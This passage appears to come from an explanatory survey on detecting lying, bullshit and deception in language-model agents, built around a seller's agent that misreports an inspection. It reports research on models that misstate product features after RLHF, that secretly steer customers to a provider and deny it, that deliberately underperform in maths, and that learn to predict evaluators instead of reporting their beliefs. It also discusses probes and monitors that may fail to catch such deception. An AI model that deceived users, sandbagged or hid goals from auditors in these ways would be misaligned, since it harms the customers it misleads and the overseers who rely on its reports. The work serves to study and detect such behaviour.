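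A checker may not need all 16 outputs, because with the best models a single stated probability gave over 90% of the above-chance concordance that the other outputs gave combined. Weaker models were less consistent and often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold.

However, nobody in this study gave the models a reason to mislead. If a seller's agent pretended in every estimate and decision that batch 7 had passed, its outputs would fit a high credence in passed(batch7) as well as an honest agent's would. The method should work better on decisions where the pretence would harm the agent's own task, such as whether to pay for a second inspection.

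### From a credence to a verdict

In the modal definitions, an agent either believes something or does not, so a checker has to convert the credence. Two cut-offs are enough. With cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8, the agent believes σ if its credence in σ is at least 0.8, believes ¬σ if the credence is at most 0.2, and believes neither if it is in between. When the agent makes a statement and intends the hearer to believe it, the verdict follows:

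| Credence that the batch passed | Agent says "passed" | Agent says "failed" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | sincere | lie |
| between 0.2 and 0.8 | bullshit | bullshit |
| 0.2 or less | lie | sincere |

The cut-offs should add up to 1, so that "passed" and "failed" are treated equally. The upper cut-off must be above 0.5, because otherwise an agent with a credence of 0.5 in σ would believe both σ and ¬σ, which would violate axiom D. The rule does not guarantee that an agent believes what follows logically from its beliefs, since two independent claims with credences of 0.8 each have a joint credence of only 0.64.

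The choice of cut-offs can change how a report is classified. If the seller's agent has a credence of 0.3 that the batch passed and reports a pass, its report is bullshit with cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8, but a lie with cut-offs of 0.35 and 0.65. Trading partners would need to agree on the cut-offs beforehand and have a policy on measurement error. If repeated measurements of the agent's credence range from 0.15 to 0.3, a checker using cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8 can rule out sincerity, but can't tell whether the report is bullshit or a lie.

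Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, avoid choosing cut-offs by defining an honest answer as the speaker's best guess, the value it considers most probable. For a yes-or-no question, this puts both cut-offs at 0.5, so almost nothing counts as bullshit. An agent with a credence of 0.51 in a pass can honestly report a pass. The definition is looser still when there are more possible answers. Suppose an agent thinks a faulty part came from one of three machines, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Under this definition it can honestly name the first machine, even though it thinks that answer is probably wrong.

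The cut-off rule classifies one statement at a time and, like the modal formula, does not capture Frankfurt's indifference to the truth. Indifference is easier to see over many statements. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure it with a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = [(μ₁ − μ₀)/s] × √(q(1 − q))

Here r is the correlation between the model's credences and its claims. The model's average credence is μ₁ for statements it claims are true and μ₀ for statements it claims are false. The standard deviation of all the credences is s, and the share of statements the model claims are true is q. Liang and colleagues measure a credence by putting the question in multiple-choice form and taking the probability that the model assigns to the first token of its answer.

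Suppose a seller's agent has credences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 that four batches passed. If it reports passes for the first two and failures for the others, then μ₁ = 0.85, μ₀ = 0.15, s = 0.354 and q = 0.5. This gives r = 0.99 and an index of 0.01. If it reverses all four reports, r is −0.99 and the index is still 0.01, so the sign of r distinguishes sincerity from systematic lying. If it reports passes for the first and last batches only, μ₁ and μ₀ are both 0.5, r is 0 and the index is 1, the maximum. Yet with cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8, two of these reports are sincere, two are lies and none is bullshit. The index is also undefined for an agent that always reports a pass, because μ₀ is undefined, even though such an agent may care least about the truth.

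Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its responses. Small Llama models acted as shopping assistants with private data about the products. After RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, the index rose by 0.285. The share of responses claiming that a product had the feature a customer wanted rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the data did not mention the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the data showed that the product lacked it. If the models believed their data and had no other information, the claims in the first case were bullshit, and those in the second were statements the models believed to be false, which lying requires. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made the models less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it.

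### Reading activations with a probe

An agent that misleads the buyer might also mislead a checker who asks neutral questions. A probe is a way to check without relying on the agent's answers. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers run the model on statements already labelled as true or false, or as lies or honest answers, and record the activations. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activations, and apply it to new text.

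In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) favour looking inside the model, partly because the usual ways of eliciting a person's credences do not work on models. An economist can pay people according to the accuracy of their forecasts, but a model cannot receive the money and may not be motivated by it.

A probe can score well without having found a belief. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even if the probe had trained on some other negations. It had evidently learned a feature that coincided with truth in the original sentences. They propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a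 belief:

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about settled facts that the model ought to know.
- **Coherence.** It gives opposite values to a sentence and its negation, gives the same value to different wordings of one claim, and also covers compound sentences.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading it works for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on it in deciding what to output.

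Representations can meet these standards to different degrees, and accuracy and coherence together are not enough to show that a representation is a belief. On a test set of settled facts, the property "true and easy to verify online" coincides with truth, and "most Westerners believe this" can be roughly as coherent as a real belief. Researchers can test for use by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes.

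### Finding lies to test a probe on

To find out whether a probe detects lies, researchers need examples in which they know what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and added instructions that led it to lie. They tested two probes, a classifier that used the model's answers to unrelated questions, and a language-model judge that read the model's written reasoning. One of the probes read the activations at the point where the model answered "did you lie in the last message?" Across 31 models, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable ones. (Some of the instructions involved role-play, which may lead a model to adopt the false belief, and then its answer is not a lie.)

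A model that lies because of something it learned in training is more worrying, so Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw. One acts on a fixed belief about the user's gender but denies having it. On these organisms, the median balanced accuracy of both probes and the question-based classifier fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so guessing gives 0.5. The judge reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the written reasoning revealed the belief.

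They had to select examples in some such way because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says requires having already detected the lie by another method. A model that learns to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may produce the words by reflex. Cooney and colleagues tested for beliefs using tasks that depend on them. For example, a model organism that believes the user is a woman should write "je suis allée" rather than "je suis allé" when translating the user's sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. On such tasks, the organisms they built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the intended gender 78% of the time. They also surveyed seven families of earlier organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

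Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, state more explicitly when they attribute a belief. They say that a model believes s in a given context if at least one of these conditions holds:

- **Contextual evidence.** The context clearly supports s, for example because a tool has returned it.
- **Neutral elicitation.** The model asserts s once the researcher makes the smallest change that removes the pressure to deny it.
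- **Training-instilled belief.** The model did well in training on data that required it to treat s as true.

If the seller's agent queried the database, got back "failed" and reported a pass, the first condition applies, and anyone with the transcript can label the report. Hollinsworth and colleagues call this a contextual falsehood. An introspective falsehood cannot be identified from the transcript alone. For example, if the seller's agent denies having a hidden preference for one supplier, the denial may be a lie, even though the same words would be honest from an agent with no such preference.

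Contextual falsehoods are easy to collect, so Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 152,980 transcripts, some honest and some containing these falsehoods. They then tested the probes on introspective falsehoods. To score a response, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's outputs for the replies "Yes" and "No".

Seven of their eight organisms came from Cooney and colleagues, whose probes had reached a median AUROC of 0.75 a few months earlier. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest statement. The new probes scored 0.90 to 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with beliefs about gender. On simulated office tasks in which some agents pursued a hidden side goal, the best probe reached 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only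 the agents' actions. The weak results from Cooney and colleagues therefore did not reflect a fixed limit on probes.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a much simpler method on the organisms. They asked each one whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This did about as well as their high-capacity probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908. The probability of an admission can be useful evidence even when a model's most likely reply is a denial.

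The probes did worst, at 0.63, on a model organism that deliberately underperforms in maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks about it. As evidence, they report that the score rose to 0.93 when the context included an example of the behaviour. However, Cooney and colleagues had found that organisms of this type reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. Both findings could be right if the belief is active while the model does maths but inactive while it talks about itself. But if researchers decide a label is wrong whenever a probe's result doesn't match it, they can't measure how often probes fail, so they need independent evidence before they relabel a case.

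### Whose belief it is

The maths organism raises the question of what has the belief, which could be the weights, one conversation, or a role the model plays in that conversation. MASK puts its neutral questions outside the pressured role, so the answers mostly reflect the weights.

Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case in five separate runs, then asked for a probability five times after each run's reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in reasoning between runs. Two copies of the seller's agent with the same weights and the same ambiguous test log could therefore reach different credences about batch 7.

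A model may also believe different things in different roles. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their eighth organism to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, while treating free-tier customers normally. With the threshold set to flag 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free-tier customers. The weights were the same in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, its denial is sincere but false, and an auditor who spoke only to that persona would miss the goal.

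Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model knows, in the context where it makes the statement, that the statement is false. Some earlier studies required only that the model believe this in some context. The narrower rule fits the formula for lying better, because the formula requires the same agent a to communicate σ and believe ¬σ. To apply this rule to the seller's agent, a checker could copy the conversation up to the disputed message, including any written reasoning, remove the incentive to mislead, and ask the copy about batch 7. The copy may lie too if some of the incentive remains, but if the checker removes too much of the context, the answer will describe a different agent's belief.

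### Whether a language model can believe anything

Cates and Sreedharan (2026), in *Mental Model-based Generation of Lies for Insider Threat Modeling*, consider it a stretch to say that chatbots lie. The liars in their paper are planning programs with an explicit model of a task and another of what a supervisor believes about it. In their view, a chatbot is not intentionally deceiving anyone if it has no model of reality that conflicts with what it says and no aim that a user's false belief would serve. That conclusion follows from the definition of lying, but whether chatbots lack such a model and such an aim has to be determined by studying them. Evidence about what they believe bears only on whether they have the model.

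Herrmann and Levinstein argue that language models could have beliefs even though they are trained to predict the next word. Some sceptics say that models cannot know anything because predicting the next word is all they do, but Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the way it achieves the goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans came to track the truth about some things as a by-product. A network might likewise predict text better if it represents which sentences are true. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may still turn out to have no representation that meets the four standards.

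Interpretationist philosophers such as Dennett require only that attributing beliefs to a system successfully predicts its behaviour, not that the system contains a representation of them. Smolin and Wilder quote a version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman in which the predictions also assume that the system is rational. By this test, the concordance figures are direct evidence that capable models have beliefs about patients, players and experiments. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every prediction and still refuse to call the hidden number a belief.

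To someone checking an agent for deception, how well an attributed belief predicts the agent's behaviour matters more than whether "belief" is strictly the right word. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that behaviour alone would reveal stable beliefs, because models did little except produce text. An agent that queries databases and spends money provides much more behaviour to test. Evidence from the model's internal states is still valuable when the agent has a reason to control how its behaviour looks.

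### What training for honesty cannot guarantee

Checkers would have less need to measure beliefs if developers could train models to report them honestly. Friedl and colleagues study this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where a latent fact is one that the developers cannot observe. In one of their examples, an engineer trains a model to say whether code is correct. Even if every grade the engineer gives in training is right, the model may have learned either to report its own best guess or to predict the engineer's verdict, because both policies get a perfect score. The policies give different answers when the model finds a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, since a model that predicts the verdict will still answer "correct". Friedl and colleagues call an agent that predicts the verdict an evaluation simulator.

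Friedl and colleagues' proofs use causal influence diagrams, graphs of how facts, decisions and rewards affect one another. One diagram describes the real environment and another the agent's beliefs about it. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest expected reward however the probabilities in the environment shift. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, training may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

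The second theorem, which gives the paper its title, assumes that the training method does not favour any agent over another that is equally capable in the training conditions. Real methods may do so, and the theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce each agent. The framework also assumes that feedback depends only on what the developers can observe, that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes. Under these assumptions, training cannot guarantee honesty, though it may still often produce it. More encouragingly, Friedl and colleagues also prove that if an agent is capable enough and has enough information to identify the right answer, its best guess is the truth, and an honest policy is also a truthful one.

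If a batch has a defect that the inspectors cannot see, the seller's agent might give neutral answers that match what the inspectors would write rather than its own credence. A test like MASK would then classify a lie as honest. Developers could instead base their feedback on activations, a case the theorem does not cover, but they would need a probe that correctly identifies beliefs on the questions for which they have no labels.

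## Testing the belief axioms on language models

An agent that obeys BIC's belief axioms never believes both a sentence and its negation, believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and is aware of what it does and doesn't believe. People fall short of this standard and so do language models, so a checker needs to know which results about lying depend on which axiom. In the proofs that Sakama and colleagues give, the main results use the belief axioms as follows:

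| Result | Belief axioms used |
|---|---|
| No statement is both sincere and a lie | D (consistency) |
| Two sincere statements make a sincere conjunction | K (closure) |
| A lie joined to another lie, or to an intentional sincere statement, is a lie | K |
| A liar believes that it is lying | K, 4 (awareness of beliefs) |
| A bullshitter believes that it is bullshitting | K, 5 (awareness of missing beliefs) |
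| Nobody can bullshit about their own beliefs | 4, 5 |
| Nobody can sincerely say "σ, but I don't believe σ" | K, D, 4 |

### Consistency

To test consistency, a researcher must ask a model about both a statement and its negation. If the researcher asks only for the model's credence in "batch 7 passed" and subtracts it from 1 to get the credence in "batch 7 did not pass", the researcher assumes axiom D rather than testing it.

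Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B about statements and their negations, using 160 items that each take one of three labels. Some items, for example, were pairs of sentences in which the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For every label, they asked the model whether it was true that the label applied and whether it was true that it did not. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer showed the model rejecting both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 cases. When they asked it to write out its probabilities instead, both fell on the same side of 0.5 in only 57 cases. Much of the inconsistency therefore depends on how the researcher reads the answer. The paper also cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to almost exactly 1.

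A large inconsistency in an agent's probabilities would make the same message count as both sincere and a lie. Suppose the seller's agent gives a probability of 0.1 to both "batch 7 passed" and "batch 7 did not pass". Reporting a pass is a lie if we take its credence in a pass from the first answer, which is 0.1, but sincere if we take it from the second, which implies 0.9.

A wide gap between the cut-offs makes this conflict rare. With cut-offs of 0.15 and 0.85, it arises only if the two probabilities add up to at least 1.7 or at most 0.3. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the chances of success and failure in 60 everyday scenarios. On average, the two figures added up to between 104% and 117% for 14 of the models, about 95% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their formula shows only that the two figures are too large together, although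 they interpret a high total as optimism. Errors of this size usually move a report between neighbouring categories. For example, an agent that reports a pass, but gives 0.88 to a pass and 0.2 to a failure, counts as sincere by its first answer and as bullshitting by its second.

The errors vanished when the scenario stated the probability. A model that has read a clear test result should likewise be more consistent about it than one that has to estimate the result.

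Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent should accept given its stated probabilities but that lose money whatever happens. For example, an agent that gives 0.6 to a pass and 0.5 to a failure should be willing to pay 1.10 for two tickets, one that pays 1 on a pass and one that pays 1 on a failure, and would lose 0.10 either way. They asked models about related future events both with each question in a separate chat and with all the questions in a single chat, and they treat coherence within one chat as the weaker requirement. Since BIC describes one agent at one moment, and a model may have different beliefs in separate chats, violations within a chat count more heavily against axiom D. However, a model may be consistent within a chat only because it can see its first answer and adjust the second to match.

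The split into sincere statements, lies and bullshit requires only one of the belief axioms, consistency, which rules out believing both σ and ¬σ. The split still works if an agent fails to draw conclusions from its beliefs or is unaware of what it believes.

BIC's version of the axiom, ¬B_a ⊥, means that an agent never believes a contradiction. Deriving from this that an agent never believes both σ and ¬σ requires K, which fails for language models. A checker should therefore adopt the second claim, B_a σ → ¬B_a ¬σ, as its axiom. The cut-off rule satisfies this axiom, provided that the checker works from a single credence in σ.

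Sincerity therefore doesn't require perfectly coherent probabilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) makes the similar point that decision makers can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities.

### Closure under logical consequence

Closure fails when a checker uses cut-offs to turn credences into beliefs, even if the model's probabilities are perfect. Suppose the cut-offs are 0.15 and 0.85, and the seller's agent has a credence of 0.9 that batch 7 passed and, independently, 0.9 that batch 8 passed. Each claim is sincere on its own. The credence that both passed is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is between the cut-offs, so "both batches passed" is bullshit. The theorem that a conjunction of sincere statements is sincere therefore fails, though its converse still holds because neither part of a conjunction can be less probable than the whole.

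The effect grows with the number of claims. If an inspection report has 40 independent lines and an agent has a credence of 0.99 in each, its credence in the whole report is 0.67. With 19 independent claims at 0.9 each, its credence that all of them are true is 0.135, so it believes that at least one is false. The agent can sincerely assert the claims one at a time, but saying "all 19 are true" would be a lie if the agent intends the buyer to believe it.

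The theorem on combined lies holds up better. If the agent's credence in each of two claims is 0.1, its credence in their conjunction can be at most 0.1, and is 0.01 if the claims are independent. The agent still believes the conjunction is false, so the belief clause of the lie is satisfied. The clause is also satisfied if the agent lies about one claim at 0.1 and is sincere about an independent one at 0.9, since its credence in the conjunction is 0.09. The intention clause may not be. A buyer with a credence of 0.9 in each of two independent claims believes both, but does not believe their conjunction at 0.81, so an agent that intends the buyer to believe each claim may not intend it to believe the two together.

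Imposing K on beliefs defined by cut-offs would make the problem worse. Suppose the seller's agent knows that exactly one of ten batches failed but has no idea which. Its credence that any given batch passed is 0.9, so it believes that each one passed. With K, it would also have to believe that all ten passed, which contradicts its belief that one failed. The agent would then violate axiom D, and we could no longer distinguish its sincere statements from its lies.

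The belief axioms that survive depend on the model never rating a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) reports that GPT-3 made this error, called the conjunction fallacy, in the best-known test of it. After reading a description of an outspoken, politically active woman named Linda, the model judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites evidence that larger models break rules of logic and probability less often than smaller ones. Cho and Koshiyama tested five newer models on 50 conjunctions and found errors in 0% to 10% of them, depending on the model. The same models did worse on items in which the evidence for an outcome grew steadily stronger or weaker. Their probabilities moved the wrong way at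 some point in 27% to 47% of these items.

Models may also fail to draw a conclusion because they haven't worked it out. Filbry and colleagues built a simulated laboratory called ProteinWorld, in which a model updates its probabilities for fictional protein classes after each experiment. A program calculates the correct values. Models generally broke Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, when they answered without reasoning. Modern models that used reasoning calculated the correct probabilities and stayed consistent over ten or more results. When they could run code, they also came close to the right answer on problems with no exact formula.

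A seller's agent may have a long test log and the pass criteria in its prompt but not believe the verdict they imply, particularly if it answers without reasoning. A checker should therefore ask a copy of the agent about the verdict itself. The copy should get no more reasoning or tools than the agent had when it made its report. Otherwise the copy may find a failure that the agent never noticed, and the checker will classify an honest mistake as a lie.

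### Awareness of one's own beliefs

The evidence on axioms 4 and 5 is less direct. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a capable model's stated probability predicted its decisions well. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models whose decision thresholds the paper plots, also switched decisions close to the probability named in its instructions. But the researchers asked how likely it was that a patient was ill, whereas axiom 4 concerns what a model would say about its own belief.

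A possible counterexample is the model organism that reasoned about underperforming while it did maths but, judging by a probe, may not have believed it had this goal when asked. Some language-model agents also break promises without mentioning it in their written reasoning, but this is weak evidence because a model can leave things out of its reasoning.

Cut-offs alone cause some failures of awareness. If the cut-off is 0.85, an agent with a credence of 0.86 in σ believes σ. To believe that it believes σ, it also needs a credence of at least 0.85 that its credence in σ is above the cut-off. It may not have this if its estimates vary by a few hundredths.

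If these axioms fail, the three-clause definition of a lie still works, but an agent can lie without knowing it. If the agent denies having lied, the denial may be a sincere mistake rather than a second lie. An agent can also bullshit about its own beliefs, for example by saying "I'm confident that the batch passed" when it has no belief about how confident it is.

### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves can be true at once. Sakama and colleagues prove that no agent in BIC can sincerely communicate a sentence of this form, σ ∧ ¬B_a σ. A sincere speaker would have to believe the whole sentence. By K, it would then believe σ and believe that it does not believe σ. By axiom 4, it would also believe that it believes σ, but D rules out contradictory beliefs.

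Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran the first test of the paradox on language models. They tested Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, each with reasoning switched on and off. They made three sentences from each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", by adding "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" or "but it isn't". The models read that someone called Robin had sincerely made the statement and then judged whether it made sense.

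Overall, the models accepted the "that's okay" sentences most often, Moore's sentences less often and the contradictions least often, as people do. To test whether the models had merely memorised a particular wording, the researchers paraphrased the second half of Moore's sentence or inserted text between the halves. None of the model families accepted the altered sentences more often than the originals, though some individual models did.

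The researchers then kept the words the same and changed the situation. A teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says "The side gate is closed", and Robin says, "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is perfectly sensible, because reading a sentence aloud does not assert it. The table shows how far the share of "makes sense" answers changed, in percentage points, when Robin was reading aloud:

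| Sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's sentence, first half read from the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| "That's okay" sentence | +6 | +15 |
| "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" (not on the worksheet) | −4 | +10 |

Most of the models responded to whether Robin asserted the sentence or only read it out, so the classroom setting did not simply make them accept anything. A checker needs the same distinction when a seller's agent forwards an inspector's report and says it doesn't believe the report. The agent is not lying by forwarding the report, because it has not asserted the contents.

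Zheng and colleagues tested whether the models reach these judgements by reasoning about the speaker's beliefs. They described 12 situations that differed in the facts, in Robin's evidence and beliefs, and in whether she was asserting, reading aloud, teasing or misspeaking. In the speaker task, a model rated how likely Robin was in each situation to say that the gate was closed, that it wasn't, that she didn't know, or Moore's sentence. In the listener task, the model received Robin's words and rated how likely each situation was. A model that reasons about the speaker should consider only the situations in which Robin would say those words, according to its own ratings from the speaker task.

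As speakers, the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models came closest to following the rule "assert only what you believe", which is also BIC's condition for sincerity. In one example, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't shake the belief that it isn't. Nearly all the models expected her to say it isn't safe. Most of the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models also ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe that".

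But when the same models were told that Robin had said exactly this, they accepted the walkway situation as a likely explanation. With reasoning on, the listeners in each family accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that their speakers had ruled out. Without reasoning, the range was 2% to 34%. Listeners matched their speakers in every situation for only three of the 12 models without reasoning and one model with it.

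The models' written reasoning suggests that they use a different method. Zheng and colleagues analysed 1,741 reasoning traces, 47% of which named Moore's paradox. When the sentence came without context, 70% of the traces rejected it by citing the paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. None derived what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. Zheng and colleagues consider the sentence acceptable in the walkway case, but Claude Haiku 5.5 cited the rule every time and rejected the sentence because of it about half the time. Similarly, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models noted that a question was a classic false-belief test. Reasoning traces may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so the mismatch between speakers and listeners is stronger evidence.

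Even in the speaker task, the models predicted Robin's words rather than reporting beliefs of their own, so the study does not show whether a model is aware of what it believes. It shows that a model can correctly judge a sentence about belief by applying a learned rule. The same rule could lead a seller's agent to report a pass and then say that it believes its report, whatever its actual credence. A test of axiom 4 should therefore compare what an agent says about its beliefs with decisions that depend on them, such as whether to pay for a second inspection.

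### Reasoning about other agents' beliefs

A model could have coherent beliefs of its own and be bad at working out what others believe, or the reverse. The axioms concern the coherence of the model's own beliefs. Working out what others believe matters for half-truths and lies with an objective, because their definitions refer to what the speaker thinks the hearer believes. It also matters when a language model judges whether deception succeeded.

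Mirac Suzgun and colleagues study the second ability with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions introduced in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). One task gives a statement such as "I believe that X" and asks, "Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), they report that all 24 models they tested did worse when X was false. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's from over 90% to 14.4%. The models tended to correct the user instead of answering. The drop in accuracy was much smaller for statements about someone else, such as "Mary believes that X". According to a Nature Asia press release (2025) on the study, the newer models' accuracy fell by 1.6% in that case, compared with 34.3% for "I believe".

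Those models are now old, but Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, found the same weakness in ten more recent open-weight models. They replaced "believe" with other expressions, 18 in all. For "I vaguely remember", accuracy was 50 points higher on true claims than on false ones, while for "I seriously doubt" it was 14 points lower. The models could do the task but often checked whether the claim was true instead. When their reasoning included such a check, their accuracy on false claims was 25.1%, compared with 75.8% otherwise. For expressions such as "I believe" and "I think", an instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%.

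In the more common tests, a model reads a story and works out what a character wrongly believes. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that 34% of 41 open-weight models were sensitive to what a character would know. Both models and people more readily attributed a false belief when the text used a phrase like "John thinks" than when it described where John looked. Larger models do better. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* uses a strict score that requires consistent answers to several questions that rest on the same reasoning. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people and 12.3 for GPT-4, the best model in 2023.

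A model may score low on such a test because it gets the character's beliefs wrong or because its answers are unstable. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites an argument that these tests rely on a self-consistency that language models lack. Repeating the same question in the same words would help to distinguish the two causes, since a model that only gets the character's beliefs wrong should make the same mistake each time.

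Confusing a belief with a fact could cause a judge model to miss a successful deception. If the judge is told that batch 7 failed and is asked whether the buyer's agent believed the seller's report of a pass, it may answer "no" because the report was false. Whoever sets up the judge should tell it to identify what the buyer believed, whether or not it was true, and should test it on cases in which the buyer is known to have been wrong.

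## Establishing that a model intended to mislead

Suppose a checker has shown that the seller's agent believed batch 7 had failed when it reported a pass. The checker has yet to establish one clause of the formula for lying, I_a B_b σ, which means that the agent intended the buyer to believe the report.

The intention clause is harder to establish than the belief clause. An agent usually keeps its belief about batch 7 when the checker removes its reason to mislead, so the checker can ask a copy of the agent about the batch under neutral conditions. But an intention to mislead may exist only because of that reason and disappear with it. Researchers can also test a measure of belief on settled facts, such as the capital of France, but nobody has a list of undisputed intentions for testing a measure of intention.

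A model can also say something it knows is false without intending to mislead. Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on animals. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has made its owner wrongly believe that it needed the toilet. The dog may be tracking what its owner believes, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably producing a learned response rather than trying to make Alice believe anything.

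A model may also say something false because it is role-playing. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from the MASK benchmark in which a secret service agent has reason to hide a security breach from the President. The model assured the President that all was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as in a novel. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to fool anyone. In another case, a user who claimed to be building a bioweapon demanded a one-letter answer to a question about viruses. Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong letter and then said it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It probably wouldn't have said so if it wanted the user to trust the answer.

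### Deception in a causal game

*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni and colleagues, 2023) defines deception for agents that learn their behaviour, so no programmer has specified what they intend. Under this definition, an agent deceives someone when it intentionally causes them to believe something false that it does not itself believe.

Structural causal games make this precise. Each game is a graph whose arrows show how variables affect one another. Chance variables describe the world, such as whether the batch passed. Decision variables describe what each agent does, such as what the seller reports and whether the buyer buys. Utility variables give each agent's payoff. Some arrows show what an agent observes before it decides. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does based on what it observes, and each agent chooses the policy with the highest expected payoff.

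A shorter paper on the same definition, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (2023), gives three conditions. An agent S deceives an agent T about a sentence φ if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The paper also defines belief by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. The three conditions therefore refer to mental states, but a checker can apply them by observing what agents do in different circumstances.

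In the paper's main example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. The signaller knows its type, but its opponent does not. The signaller defends or retreats, and the opponent sees this and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller earns 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In one equilibrium (a pair of policies where neither side can do better by changing only its own), the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller that defends has deceived its opponent without asserting anything, because the opponent acts as though the signaller were strong but would attack if it knew the signaller was weak.

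The third condition holds because the signaller defends whatever its type. Its behaviour does not depend on whether it is strong, so by this definition it does not believe that it is strong. By the same definition, it does not believe that it is weak, even though it has observed its own type. Similarly, a seller's agent that reports a pass whatever the inspection found would have no belief about the batch. A checker who wants to distinguish the agent's lies from bullshit needs one of the other measures of belief, such as a credence elicited under neutral conditions.

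The conditions exclude honest accidents. If a submarine truthfully signals the location of a minefield and noise garbles the message, the submarine has not deceived the receiver, because it did not intend the resulting error. A tennis umpire who misjudges a shot and calls the ball in has not deceived the player, because the umpire believed the call.

### The counterfactual test of intention

The first condition depends on what it means to intend an outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test based on what the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so by this test she intends to make them grow.

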